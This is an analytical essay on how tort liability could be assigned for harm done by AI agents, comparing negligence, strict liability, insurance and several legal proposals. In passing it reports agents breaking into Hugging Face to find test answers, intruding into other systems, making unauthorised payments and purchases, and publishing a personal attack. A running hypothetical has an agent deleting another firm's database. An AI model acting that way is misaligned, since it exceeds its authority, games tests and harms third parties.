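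Negligence rules can also discourage developers from looking for risks. In *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum debate after the Hugging Face break-in, one commenter argued that a developer looks careless if it releases a model despite evidence of a risk, so some developers may prefer not to collect the evidence. Courts can partly correct this by treating a failure to test as carelessness. Under strict liability, the developer owes the same whether or not it tested, and testing helps it prevent harm it would have to pay for.

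The best-known difference between the rules is their effect on how much of a risky activity takes place. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, found that negligence leads careful injurers to do too much. Suppose four customers value an agent at 50, 35, 20 and 12. Each deployment costs the developer 10 in care and still causes 20 in expected harm, so its total cost to society is 30. Under strict liability, the developer has to charge at least 30, and only the first two customers buy. Under negligence, it can charge 10 because it isn't liable for accidents that happen despite its care, and all four buy. The last two deployments cost society 10 and 18 more than they are worth.

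In this example, reasonable care still leaves a 2 percent chance of harm, and third parties bear that loss because nobody compensates them. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk of harm to third parties.

The point is stronger for software because much of the care that goes into an agent is a one-off cost that benefits every copy. With the curve above and 100 deployments sharing one safety programme, the best total spend is 190. At that level, the chance of harm falls to 0.2 percent, and the combined cost of care and accidents falls from 30 to 3.9 per deployment. Under negligence, a developer that has already paid for the programme can add another customer at no further legal cost, however risky that customer's use is.

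American courts are unlikely to close this gap soon because they generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. The second condition would exclude AI agents that sell well. Shavell (2018) argues in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* that this condition is a mistake.

### Charging the maker for what is left

Guerra, Parisi and Pi tried to combine the strengths of the two rules in *Liability for robots II* (2021). Under their "manufacturer residual liability", a careless operator pays for the harm and a careless victim bears it. If both took proper care, the manufacturer pays, whether or not the robot was defective. Operators and victims then take care to avoid bearing the loss, and the manufacturer has reason to fund research that makes the robot safer.

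The manufacturer would pass the cost on to customers, and Guerra and colleagues count this as an advantage. In the running example, a developer that spends 10 has to charge 30 to cover care and expected damages, while a rival that spends nothing has to charge 40. The safer agent is cheaper, so customers choose it even if they know nothing about safety. A fee that depends on usage also discourages deployments worth less than their expected harm, and many AI developers already bill by usage.

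This result depends on the developer bearing its own agent's accident costs and competing on price. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a general-purpose model provider and the companies that build on it. Making the provider liable as well as those companies raises safety investment directly, but it also lowers profits, which leaves less to invest. Either effect can be larger. In one case the provider recovers its liability costs through higher access fees, and nobody's safety spending changes. Higher fees would do more for safety if they varied with each customer's safety record.

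Guerra and colleagues deliberately exclude unsupervised machines, because these have no operator whose care a rule could encourage. Their rule therefore fits agents at the middle levels of autonomy best. They also treat the manufacturer as a single firm, so their rule does not determine how a model maker and an agent builder should share a loss.

The result also assumes that operators take care. If courts blamed the operator in 60 percent of accidents, the developer would expect to bear only 40 percent of the losses, and in the running example it would spend nothing on safety. Guerra and colleagues expect manufacturers to add recording to their products so that they can prove an operator's carelessness. Better logs would help everyone, but the same motive could lead a developer to design the product so that the operator usually looks careless.

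Shavell (2019), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (*Journal of Legal Studies*, 2020), made the more radical proposal that owners whose automated cars collide pay damages to the state instead of to each other. If each owner loses $25,000, the accident costs society $50,000. Under ordinary strict liability, each owner compensates the other and still ends up $25,000 poorer, as if there were no liability. If each paid the state, each would bear both losses, the full $50,000. The same holds if the manufacturers pay and recover the money through a fee per mile.

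Under this rule, shares also need not add up to 100 percent, since the state can collect the full loss from more than one party. But the rule suits AI agents less well than cars. In most of the agent cases so far, one side caused the harm and a stranger suffered it, and Shavell thinks ordinary strict liability, with a defence for the victim's carelessness, may work tolerably well there. Payment to the state also gives the parties a shared interest in hiding the accident, and Shavell relies on automated cars recording their own collisions to prevent this. When Anthropic told two organisations that its models had broken into their systems, neither had noticed. Victims who would receive nothing have little reason to look for such harm.

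### Prompts instead of care

The calculations so far assume that the developer cannot change its share. If the share depends on a measured level of autonomy, the developer can also reduce its share by lowering the measured level. Suppose the agent is at level 4, where the developer's share is 0.8. Adding approval prompts costs 2 and moves the agent to level 2, where the share is 0.2. Suppose also that users click "approve" without reading, so the prompts prevent no harm.

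| Developer's choice | Share | Developer's expected cost | Deployer's expected cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care of 10, no prompts | 0.8 | 26 | 4 | 30 |
| No care, no prompts | 0.8 | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Prompts, no care | 0.2 | 10 | 32 | 42 |
| Prompts and care of 10 | 0.2 | 16 | 16 | 32 |

The developer adds the prompts and drops the care, because that costs it 10 instead of 26. The agent becomes twice as likely to cause harm and the deployer's expected bill rises eightfold, while the official level of autonomy goes down. Tesla insisted that its city-streets system was only Level 2, which shows that firms pay attention to such boundaries.

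Deployers could stop this if they knew how safe each agent was. The careful agent saves the deployer 28 and costs the developer 16 more, so both would gain if it sold for between 16 and 28 more. But Guerra and colleagues point out that buyers usually cannot judge a robot's safety at purchase, and the same is true of agents. A large bank may test two agents side by side, but a small design studio will probably just compare prices.

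In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that people blame the human closest to an automated system for failures that person had little control over, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447. An employee of the deployer who has approved 300 commands in a day and misses the one that deletes a database is in the same position. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* finds that current liability rules already expose the supervisor who approves the last step and spare the designer of the memory or retrieval software that caused the error.

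Evidence from other fields suggests that routine approval is often weak evidence of careful review. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006), a review of studies of prescribing software, found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96 percent of warnings. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months with the help of an automated system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Anthropic found that experienced users of its coding agent switch to full auto-approval more often than beginners, which is consistent with this pattern.

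A high approval rate does not prove that reviewers are careless, however. If 96 percent of an agent's proposals are sensible, a diligent reviewer will approve 96 percent of them, and many of the drug warnings were probably irrelevant. The value of prompts depends on how often reviewers stop the bad proposals. If they caught 30 percent of the harmful actions, expected harm would fall from 40 to 28, and the total cost to society of using prompts alone would be 30, the same as with proper care. Above that rate, replacing care with prompts would be an improvement.

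Confirmation prompts can also fail to appear. OpenAI designed Operator, its web-browsing agent, to ask before making a purchase, but it spent $31.43 of a *Washington Post* reporter's money on eggs without asking (Haykel 2025, *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*).

### Three ways to make relabelling pay less

A court could use the session log to score the oversight that took place, not the oversight the product advertises. To produce better evidence, a deployer could occasionally insert a request that any attentive person would reject. Airport security already tests screeners this way, using software that projects images of weapons onto X-rays of ordinary bags. Under this rule, developers would gain nothing from approval prompts that don't lead to real oversight. The drawback is that the developer's share of liability would depend on how attentive its customers' employees are, which it can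 influence through design but cannot control.

The law could instead raise the developer's duty of care with autonomy and hold the developer liable for the whole loss if it breaches that duty. If the duty at level 4 is to spend 10 on care, a developer that breaches it expects to pay 40. But developers would again have a reason to relabel if the duty falls at lower levels. If the only duty at level 2 is to provide prompts, the developer can spend 2, reach level 2 and owe nothing. The duty at lower levels would have to require prompts that work, or at least prompts that the developer has tested on real users.

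Joint liability protects the victim, but it makes developers more careful mainly when deployers are likely to be insolvent, because the developer ends up paying the deployer's 80 percent only in those cases. If deployers fail to pay in a fraction k of cases, the developer's real share at level 2 is 0.2 + 0.8k, which in the example reaches one half only when k is 37.5 percent.

Making the steps between levels smaller would help more than any of these on its own. Suppose prompts lowered the developer's share only from 0.8 to 0.6. The developer would still add them, but it would also keep spending 10 on care, so the only waste would be the 2 that the prompts cost. The dangerous relabelling in the example happens only when a change of level takes the share below one half. But a schedule that never drops that low would shift much less of the loss between the parties, which was the reason for grading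 liability by autonomy.

### Developers who cannot pay

Every rule so far assumes that a developer can pay what it owes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses injurers who cannot. An injurer with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because that is all it can lose. It therefore takes too little care and engages in activities that it would avoid if it had to pay in full.

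In the running example, with amounts in thousands of dollars, a developer with assets A under strict liability expects to lose 0.04A without care and 10 + 0.02A with care. It therefore spends the 10 only if A is above 500. Under negligence it compares 0.04A with a certain cost of 10, so it takes care if A is above 250. Shavell's general result is also that negligence induces care at lower asset levels than strict liability does, because care removes liability entirely rather than just making it less likely.

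*On the Judgment Proof Problem* qualifies this. If care costs money rather than effort, strict liability can produce more care than a negligence rule, because money a firm spends on safety is no longer available to pay victims. In the example, this only lowers the strict liability threshold from 500 to 490.

Graduated shares have little effect on such firms. A start-up with assets of 300 would owe 200 at level 2 and 800 at level 4, but it could pay only 300 of the 800. It spends nothing on care at either level. Firms can also limit their assets on purpose. A participant in the forum debate pointed out that anyone facing heavy liability for running an AI would set up a limited company to run it. Shavell suggests that courts extend liability to others who have assets and some control over the injurer, such as a parent company. For agents, the obvious candidate is the maker of the model that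 the start-up runs, if that maker can see what its customers do.

### Insurance

When firms cannot pay for the harm they cause, lawmakers often make insurance compulsory, because few such firms will buy it voluntarily. A developer that has assets of 300 and takes no care expects to lose 12 without insurance. Full cover would cost it 40, and most of that would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victim.

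Whether compulsory insurance improves safety depends on whether the insurer can check the developer's care and price accordingly. If it can, the premium is 40 without care and 20 with care of 10, so the developer spends the 10 and pays 30 in total instead of 40. If it cannot, the premium is the same either way and the developer spends nothing on care. For a firm with assets of 600, this is worse than having no insurance, because the firm would have taken care if its own money had been at stake. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, adds that such requirements can shut out small firms that could have run a worthwhile business.

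*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI-related losses seen so far. But in November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from business policies, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI from general liability cover. A business may therefore lose cover for its agents when it renews its policy, even if it hasn't changed anything it does.

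Specialists have started selling insurance that covers only AI. The start-up Armilla launched a policy through Lloyd's of London in 2025 that pays out when an AI system performs materially worse than it did at the outset. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company audits agents against its own standard and ties insurance to the results. These products come closest to the case in Shavell's model where the insurer can observe how much care the insured takes. They also give developers a reason to keep good records, regardless of how the law treats autonomy.

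Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, favour compulsory insurance for some uses of AI, with premiums linked to safety standards and certification. They also explain that the risk is hard to insure because most agents run on models built by a few companies, so one flaw could cause thousands of losses at once. Car insurers don't face this problem because they can treat crashes as independent of one another.

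### Losses too large for any firm

Insurance stops working when a single loss could exceed what any insurer would cover. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, an essay in Noema magazine, Gabriel Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The developer would go bankrupt, and ordinary damages cannot deter harm beyond that point because it would make no difference to the developer's finances.

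*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil) proposes making developers pay for a catastrophe in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases. Suppose an agent has a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 million loss and a 0.01 percent chance of causing a $1 billion loss. The expected harm is $10,000 from the smaller accident and $100,000 from the catastrophe. A developer with $50 million in assets can expect to pay at most $5,000 for the catastrophe, which leaves $95,000 of expected harm that it doesn't pay for. If the smaller accident happened, a court could add $9.5 million in punitive damages to the $1 million in compensation. Since that accident has a 1 percent chance, the developer would then expect to pay the missing $95,000.

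The smaller accident has to resemble the catastrophe for this to work. A break-in like OpenAI's would be a natural candidate, since it did modest damage but the same behaviour could do far more harm elsewhere. Suppose a developer could spend 20 to prevent every small accident while leaving the catastrophic risk unchanged. Its expected payments would fall from 110 to 5, but society would gain 10 from the 20 spent. In the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that liability could lead developers to remove the warning signs without doing much about the danger. He would therefore base damages on how much preventing the smaller harm also reduces the uninsurable risk. A judge would find that relationship very hard to estimate.

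Weil also concedes that the method deters only disasters that smaller, more likely incidents tend to precede. Existing law is another obstacle. American courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the U.S. Supreme Court held that few awards above a single-digit multiple of compensation would be constitutional. The multiple in the example is 9.5. For a catastrophe ten times as large it would be 99.5, and the developer could not pay the award, so the problem that punitive damages were meant to solve would return.

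### Does liability hold back useful products?

Critics worry more that liability will keep products off the market than that developers will take too little care. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* argues that technologies such as Covid vaccines, rocket launches and social media flourished partly because the law limited liability for them, and that lawsuits could halt the growth of American software. The essay proposes that AI systems negotiate contracts dividing the risk between the developer and its business customers, with provisions to compensate outsiders, and that developers who take part be protected from lawsuits. A reader replied that the hard cases concern an injured stranger who has no contract with anyone. For example, the gym whose booking system an agent allegedly broke into could not have negotiated terms beforehand.

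Theory partly supports this worry. A developer under strict liability bears the whole cost of accidents but rarely collects the whole benefit of a new product, because customers and imitators keep part of it. The developer may therefore drop a product that would have done more good than harm. Most of the evidence on how often this happens comes from physical goods.

*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared American manufacturers with different liability costs. At low and moderate costs, firms with higher liability costs spent more on research, and liability raised the average firm's ratio of research spending to sales by about 15 percent. The relationship turned negative only at very high costs. The study was observational, so other differences between industries may explain some of the pattern.

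In *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), Galasso and Luo used changes in state law as a natural experiment. They found that when American states limited the damages that patients could win from doctors and hospitals, patenting of medical devices fell by about 14 percent. A plausible explanation is that doctors who face less liability are less eager to buy devices that make treatment safer. This suggests that holding deployers of AI agents liable could create demand for safety tools.

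Their later study, *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), points the other way. Around 1990, after a maker of jaw implants went bankrupt, patients harmed by the implants sued DuPont, which had supplied a raw material. Litigation over silicone breast implants followed, and large suppliers stopped selling to implant makers. Patenting of implants fell by roughly a third compared with other medical devices, while the suppliers' own patenting showed no significant change. The suppliers had many other customers, so the harm fell on small firms that could not replace the materials.

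Fear of lawsuits can also delay a product without stopping it. Marchant and Bazzi (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, called manufacturers' concern about liability one of the greatest roadblocks to automated cars and thought the concern justified. Driverless taxis nevertheless carry paying passengers in several American cities, even though their operators can be sued like any other company.

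The implant case is the closest parallel to a graduated regime that moves most of the loss to the model maker as autonomy rises. A model maker that had to cover the losses of its poorer customers might stop supplying them, as the implant suppliers did, or allow only low levels of autonomy. In 1998 Congress protected implant suppliers with a law that shields companies that only provide raw materials or parts meeting the agreed specifications. A model maker has a weaker claim to that protection, because its training largely determines how the finished agent chooses its steps. Losing some customers may also be acceptable if they were running dangerous agents.

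## Should liability turn on something other than autonomy?

A court can take an agent's independence into account without assigning it an autonomy level. Scholars and legislators have proposed rules that depend instead on who approved a step, what the deployer knew, what job the agent was doing, or whether a person who did the same thing would have broken the law.

### Comparing the agent's steps with the user's plan

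Yao would have courts compare the agent's steps with the plan that the user accepted. The idea draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who explains joint action as people responding to each other and having plans that fit together. Agents imitate cooperation well enough that users trust them and check less, and losses tend to arise where the imitation fails. Yao does not claim that software shares plans in Bratman's sense.

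Yao names three types of interaction: pure tool use, joint planning and autonomous drift. Joint planning includes cases where the agent follows the person's instructions and cases where the person follows the agent's advice. Each type has a counterpart in existing American law.

| What happened | Closest existing rule | Who would usually answer for the harm |
|---|---|---|
| The person controls every step | Product defects and missing warnings | The producer, if the tool was defective |
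| The agent picks the means to the person's goal | Hiring an independent contractor | The developer or deployer, unless the user controlled or knowingly approved the means |
| The person acts on the agent's advice | Professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation | The user who failed to check, or the developer if the product hid its uncertainty |
| The agent replaces the person's goal with another | An employee's frolic | The developer |

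An independent contractor agrees to produce a result and chooses the methods, as a builder does when repairing a wall. The customer is generally not liable if the builder carelessly damages the house next door.

The court would look only at the harmful step and use the agent's log to answer four questions. Did a person set an overall goal? Do the agent's recorded subgoals connect that goal to the harmful step? Was the step within the agent's permissions? Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary, for example by doing something irreversible, without asking for confirmation? The case is joint planning if the log connects the step to the goal, even if nobody authorised the step; otherwise, the agent drifted.

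Sebastian Heyneman's Davos sponsorship counts as joint planning under this test, because the agent committed the money to get him access to the event. Yao thinks a general request for meetings does not authorise a five-figure payment. The developer or deployer may therefore be liable for letting the agent agree to such a payment with no spending cap or confirmation. Heyneman would bear part of the loss if he had knowingly given the agent general authority to pay.

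The software maintainer's case changes type as it goes on. The coding agent's operator began with a lawful goal, but the agent drifted when it responded to a rejected fix with a personal attack. It then published the attack, which raises the question of why the software did not require a review. The operator's liability would depend on how much autonomy they had knowingly granted and whether they ignored warning signs, so autonomy is still one of the relevant facts.

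Yao derives a "Reasonable Agent" standard for developers from these cases. The agent must get confirmation before a high-risk act, show its sources and its uncertainty, check periodically that its work still serves the user's goal, and keep records that nobody can alter undetected. A judge can check for these features without judging the model's outputs. If the firm that controlled the logging kept poor records, the court could treat that as evidence of a defect or make the firm disprove its liability.

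The standard also covers users who switch confirmations off. Users who make an informed choice to do so bear more of the blame, but only for the kind of act they had in mind. For example, a user who let an agent send replies unattended would not bear more of the blame if it published false accusations about a third party.

The comparison with contractors is weaker than it looks. The law can spare the builder's customer because the neighbour can sue the builder, but nobody can sue an agent. The analogy explains why the user might escape liability, but the case for holding the developer liable has to be that the developer built an agent without suitable limits. A control test also favours the user who delegates most and watches least, the same perverse result that fixed shares produced for the design studio.

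Yao's distinction between using an unauthorised means and adopting a new goal will also be hard to apply in some cases. OpenAI's agents were clearly serving their task when they broke into Hugging Face to find test answers, but experts could disagree about the agents that later dropped their own question to help the group. Yao accepts that nobody has yet tested the framework against court decisions, and that users may get into the habit of approving every prompt.

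### Ordinary tort law, with repairs

Herbosch sees less need for new categories. He would let victims who did not choose the technology claim against both the developer and the deployer. Examples are a patient whose doctor uses AI to read scans and a cyclist hit by the driver of a partly automated car. Leaving the loss with such victims would not lead anyone to take more care.

Herbosch would in principle hold developers strictly liable. He makes an exception where the deployer made an informed and voluntary choice to rely on the system, and another where the system brings large benefits to people who do not pay for it. In the second case, he would spread part of the loss through insurance or public subsidy.

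Under Herbosch's rule, deployers would be liable only for carelessness, but their duty of care would rise with what they knew. A doctor using a simple classification tool, with full information about its limits, would face something close to strict liability. The driver of a self-driving car would owe a lesser duty, because nobody can understand all the ways such a car might fail. High autonomy can therefore reduce the deployer's duty, but only to the extent that it makes the agent harder to understand.

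This gives the developer a reason to explain its product, but also a reason to overload users with warnings. Herbosch limits that tactic by also counting the agent's complexity, its setting and the deployer's expertise, so a long manual would not be enough. The court then has to decide what the deployer actually understood, and a log records that less well than it records approvals.

Besides treating bad training data as a manufacturing defect, he proposes that courts asking whether a safer design was available should consider the option of using no AI if people could do the job. He also suggests that courts could extend a doctrine from medical cases that lets patients recover some damages for a lost chance of getting better, even if they cannot prove that proper treatment would have cured them.

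Suppose a developer's careless testing raises the chance that an agent deletes a client's data from 3 to 5 percent, and each deletion costs $100,000. Among 100 clients, five lose their data, and carelessness accounts for two of the five losses. Each victim can show only a 40 percent chance that better testing would have prevented the loss. The usual standard of proof requires more than 50 percent, so all five get nothing. If courts awarded damages in proportion to the probability, each would get $40,000, and the developer would pay $200,000 in total, which equals the harm its carelessness caused.

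Herbosch and Yao disagree about foreseeability. Herbosch argues that only the category of harm must be foreseeable, and that for current systems it usually is. Yao accepts that this can establish a duty of care, but doubts that it helps a court divide the blame between a user and a developer who could both have foreseen some kind of harm.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that California sued the OpenAI Foundation on 16 November 2026. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. As the paper describes it, the claim needs no finding about how autonomous the models were.

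### Objective standards for agents without intentions

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) proposes two ways to handle claims that require intent, such as those over hacking. Courts could presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They could also replace the question of intent with an objective test of whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program acted reasonably.

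The law normally considers a person's state of mind in order to protect human freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that a man who had sent threatening messages had some awareness of their effect, because a stricter rule might deter people from lawful speech. Ayres and Balkin point out that today's programs have no liberty to protect and no fear of lawsuits, so this reason for considering state of mind does not apply to them.

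Their central principle is that nobody should "obtain a reduced duty of care by substituting an AI agent" for a human one. That would close the gap the tool label leaves when a firm replaces its clerks with software. The agent's level of autonomy would not affect the result, just as an employer cannot escape liability by proving that its clerk worked alone.

Ayres and Balkin are less clear about how the principle applies to a careful firm. A firm that chose and supervised its agent well is still liable for the agent's careless deletion if the court judges the agent's conduct by the standard of a reasonable clerk and attributes it to the firm, but not if the court judges only the firm's own conduct. They describe both approaches, and allow for negligence, strict liability or a still higher standard depending on the field.

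Ayres and Balkin prefer to compare developers with makers of defective products. If a language model invents a crime for a real person, they would ask whether its developers filtered, tested and updated it properly. They reject the comparison with a careless journalist because the model does no research. Where one firm trains a model, a second adapts it and a third offers it to the public, each would owe a duty that matches its role. A person who asks the model about someone's crimes and publishes the answer must take reasonable steps to check it, though Ayres and Balkin think that duty may relax as models become more reliable.

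### Agency law and hidden principals

Existing agency law does not treat programs as agents, but several scholars want to borrow from it. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* lists negligent hiring, negligent supervision and vicarious liability among the ways a principal can be liable. Negligent hiring and supervision are easy to apply to AI because they concern the deployer's own conduct. A studio that gives an untested agent all its passwords makes much the same mistake as one that hires a bookkeeper without checking references. Vicarious liability for a program would require a change in the law.

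In the published version of *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) is cautious about how far the analogy between AI and human agents goes. He argues that the usual remedies for disloyal or careless agents (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) may fail with software that acts at great speed and scale and makes decisions nobody can interpret.

Agency law assumes that an agent works for the person who appointed it, but Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that developers keep shaping what an AI agent does after a user appoints it. Lee calls the developer a "shadow principal", whose influence is persistent, extensive and hidden from the user, though incomplete. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a shopping agent whose developer has quietly configured it to favour retailers that share their revenue. Lee would adapt agency law's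 existing tools, such as an agent's duty of loyalty to its principal, to cover developers.

Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) proposes that developers and deployers of consumer agents should owe users a duty of loyalty, particularly in finance and health care. U.S. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would require consumer agents to act within a documented authorisation that the user can limit and revoke, and to keep records of their actions.

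These rules would help the customer of a biased shopping agent much more than they would help a stranger. Neither the studio's agent nor its developer owes any loyalty to the translation agency whose database disappeared. Under Lee's idea, the translation agency could still claim against both the studio and the developer if courts accepted the developer as a second principal and made principals answer for an agent's wrongs. The court would then have to consider how far the developer's choices had shaped the harmful act. That influence often grows as the user decides less, so evidence about autonomy would be relevant again.

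None of this requires an AI agent to become a legal person. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, conclude that attributing an agent's conduct to people and firms achieves the practical results that supporters of personhood want. Shruti Rajagopalan notes, in an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), that corporations, Hindu idols and rivers with legal personality have always acted through human officeholders whom the law could find and question. A legal person with no such officeholder and no money would be of little use to a victim.

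### Rules that depend on the job

Most duties in the EU's AI Act depend on what a system is for. Software that ranks job applicants is generally high-risk, while software that recommends films is not, however independently either one works. Providers of high-risk systems must assess the dangers of foreseeable misuse and build in automatic logging. People affected by certain important decisions can demand an explanation of the system's role. Autonomy is a secondary factor. Article 14 requires human oversight to match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use.

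The Act does not itself compensate victims, but a breach of its safety rules can trigger the product liability directive's presumption of a defect.

A list of risky uses suits software with one purpose, but a general-purpose agent might both screen job applicants and tidy a server. The studio's agent destroyed a $100,000 database while clearing storage space, a task that no one lists as dangerous. The danger came from the old password it found and its freedom to delete, and classifying agents by task would not account for either.

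### Would it be a wrong if a person did it?

Legislators in Rhode Island have proposed a test that requires neither an autonomy scale nor a list of uses. State senator Victoria Gu, one of the bill's sponsors, told the local news site What's Up Newp (2025) that the bill was about cases where an AI system "does something harmful that the user never intended".

The House version, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), would make developers of the largest models strictly liable to people who were not using the model. The victim would have to show that the AI caused the injury by conduct that would be negligence, an intentional wrong or a crime if an adult of sound mind had done it. The developer would be liable only if neither the user nor any firm that had adapted the model intended that conduct or could have anticipated it. The bill covers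 models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million, and some versions adapted from them. It excludes defamation claims.

The court would presume that an AI had whatever state of mind its conduct would show in a person, and the developer could not reply that software has no mind. This would remove the obstacle that hacking victims face. A human assistant who broke into a fitness studio's booking system to free a place would have committed an intentional wrong, so the same conduct by an agent would meet the test. The developer would still avoid liability if it proved that the system had met the standard of care for people who do the same work, or if the system had merely performed less well than the user expected, without doing anything that would be wrongful in a person.

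The condition about anticipation could weaken the rule over time. Each published break-in makes it easier to argue that a user should have anticipated the next one. If that argument succeeded, the developer would no longer be strictly liable, and the victim would have to sue the user or prove that the developer was careless.

The bill did not become law. A Senate committee held the companion bill for further study in March 2025 (FastDemocracy, *SB 358*, 2025), and BillTrack50 lists it as dead that June (*RI S0358*, 2025). A revised House bill followed on 27 February 2026 (LegiPlex, *Rhode Island House Bill H8052*, 2026), and there is no sign that it has passed.

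The revised text, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), drops the size threshold and protects users as well as strangers. It also replaces the condition about anticipation with a clearer one, under which the developer is liable if neither the user nor any intermediary intended the conduct or negligently caused it. However, a firm that adapts someone else's model would count as both a developer and an intermediary, which leaves its liability unclear.

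The revision also turns the comparison with human workers into an "absolute defense", which would block claims under existing law as well. Suppose a developer's agent makes as many mistakes as a careful bookkeeper, and the developer knows of a cheap fix that would halve them but does not apply it. A court today might find that careless, but under the revised bill the developer would owe nothing. Herbosch argues for the opposite rule, under which developers would still have a reason to improve systems that already outperform people.

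Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) objected that products often combine several models from different teams, and that a model's original developer has little visibility into or control over how others use it. The bill partly addresses this, since the original developer would not be liable if the firm in between was careless. If everyone else was careful, the developer would pay for conduct it could not see, which the sponsors presumably intend.

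### Legal duties for the agent itself

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes imposing legal duties directly on AI agents by making them "legal actors", which have duties and can break them but have no rights. The reverse already exists for young children, since the law protects them but expects less of them than of adults. The proposal is aimed at agents as capable as human experts at any computer task, and it calls for developers to build them to refuse illegal orders, above all in government.

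They reject the objection that an agent is only a tool. Nobody blames a knife for a stabbing, but if a knife could recognise that someone was about to commit murder with it and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. They think an agent that can reason about the law and adjust its behaviour is more like that knife. The Hugging Face logs support half of this argument, because some agents questioned the attack in writing but only some of those stayed out of it.

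Since an agent has no money, victims would still need a claim against people. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several possible duties, such as strict liability for anyone who deploys an agent that does not reliably follow the law. Courts could also treat using such an agent as careless in itself, and could award compensation for purely financial losses when the agent acted unlawfully. Compensation for these losses would help the victims who are worst off under current law.

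They doubt that lawsuits after harm occurs will be enough where the stakes are high. Agents may hide what they did, causation may be hard to prove, companies may be unable to pay, and legal immunities often protect governments. They therefore favour testing whether an agent follows the law before a government deploys it, but are undecided about what to require of private firms.

### The deleted database under each rule

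In the design studio's case, under the same assumptions, an agent at level 4 would have chosen the translation agency's database itself.

| Rule | Who pays the $100,000 | What has to be proved | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao | The developer; the studio shares the loss if it knowingly gave blanket authority | The agent chose the deletion, and the product required no confirmation | Session log; product settings |
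| Herbosch | The developer; the studio too, if it relied on the agent unreasonably | The agent caused the loss; for the studio, what it knew about the risk | Log; the developer's warnings; the studio's expertise |
| Ayres and Balkin | The studio, the developer or both | A reasonable assistant would not have deleted the database, or someone designed or supervised the agent carelessly | Normal practice for human staff; design and testing records |
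| European Parliament's 2020 draft, for systems outside the high-risk class | Either firm, unless it proves that it was not at fault | The system caused the loss; each firm must then prove its care | The firms' own records |
| Rhode Island's 2025 bill | The developer, if the model is large enough | A person would have committed a wrong, and the studio could not have anticipated it | Log; training costs; what the studio knew |
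| Rhode Island's 2026 bill | The developer | A person would have committed a wrong, and the studio was not careless | Log; the studio's conduct |
| O'Keefe and colleagues, with strict liability for deployers | The studio | The agent broke the law and was not built to follow it reliably | Log; tests of how the agent responds to legal limits |

Suppose the agent proposed deleting this database and an employee agreed, as in the level 2 version. Yao would hold the studio liable for approving the means. Under either Rhode Island bill, the developer would argue that the user intended the deletion. Herbosch would ask whether the prompt told the employee who owned the database and where the password came from. All these rules treat the approval as important, but the prompt's wording can matter just as much.

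This change matters much less under Ayres and Balkin's principle. A firm is responsible for what its assistant does on its behalf, whether or not a manager agreed to it, so the employee's approval would only add a second ground for liability.

If the agent were instead at level 5, so that nobody saw even the general plan, very little in the table would change. The developer would still have supplied an agent that could delete other people's data without asking, and a person who did the same would still have committed a wrong. The studio would look less careful, so it might pay more under Herbosch's rule or lose the protection of the 2026 bill's condition on negligence.

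### When several firms' agents cause one loss

Suppose the studio's agent, which company X built, passes parts of the job to other companies' agents. Y's agent lists the accounts that nobody has opened for ten months, and Z's agent deletes whatever X's agent tells it to. The translation agency uses its database once a year, so Y's agent correctly lists its account. The three agents together destroy the database, although Y's list is accurate, X's agent relies on a list that is nearly always a good guide to what can be deleted, and Z's agent follows a normal instruction.

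No single autonomy level describes all three agents. X's agent is at level 4 because the studio approved X's general plan. Y's agent runs all day with nobody watching but can only read. A rater could put Z's agent at level 4 because it waits for approval, or at level 5 because the approval comes from software. Averaging the three levels would not help decide who should pay.

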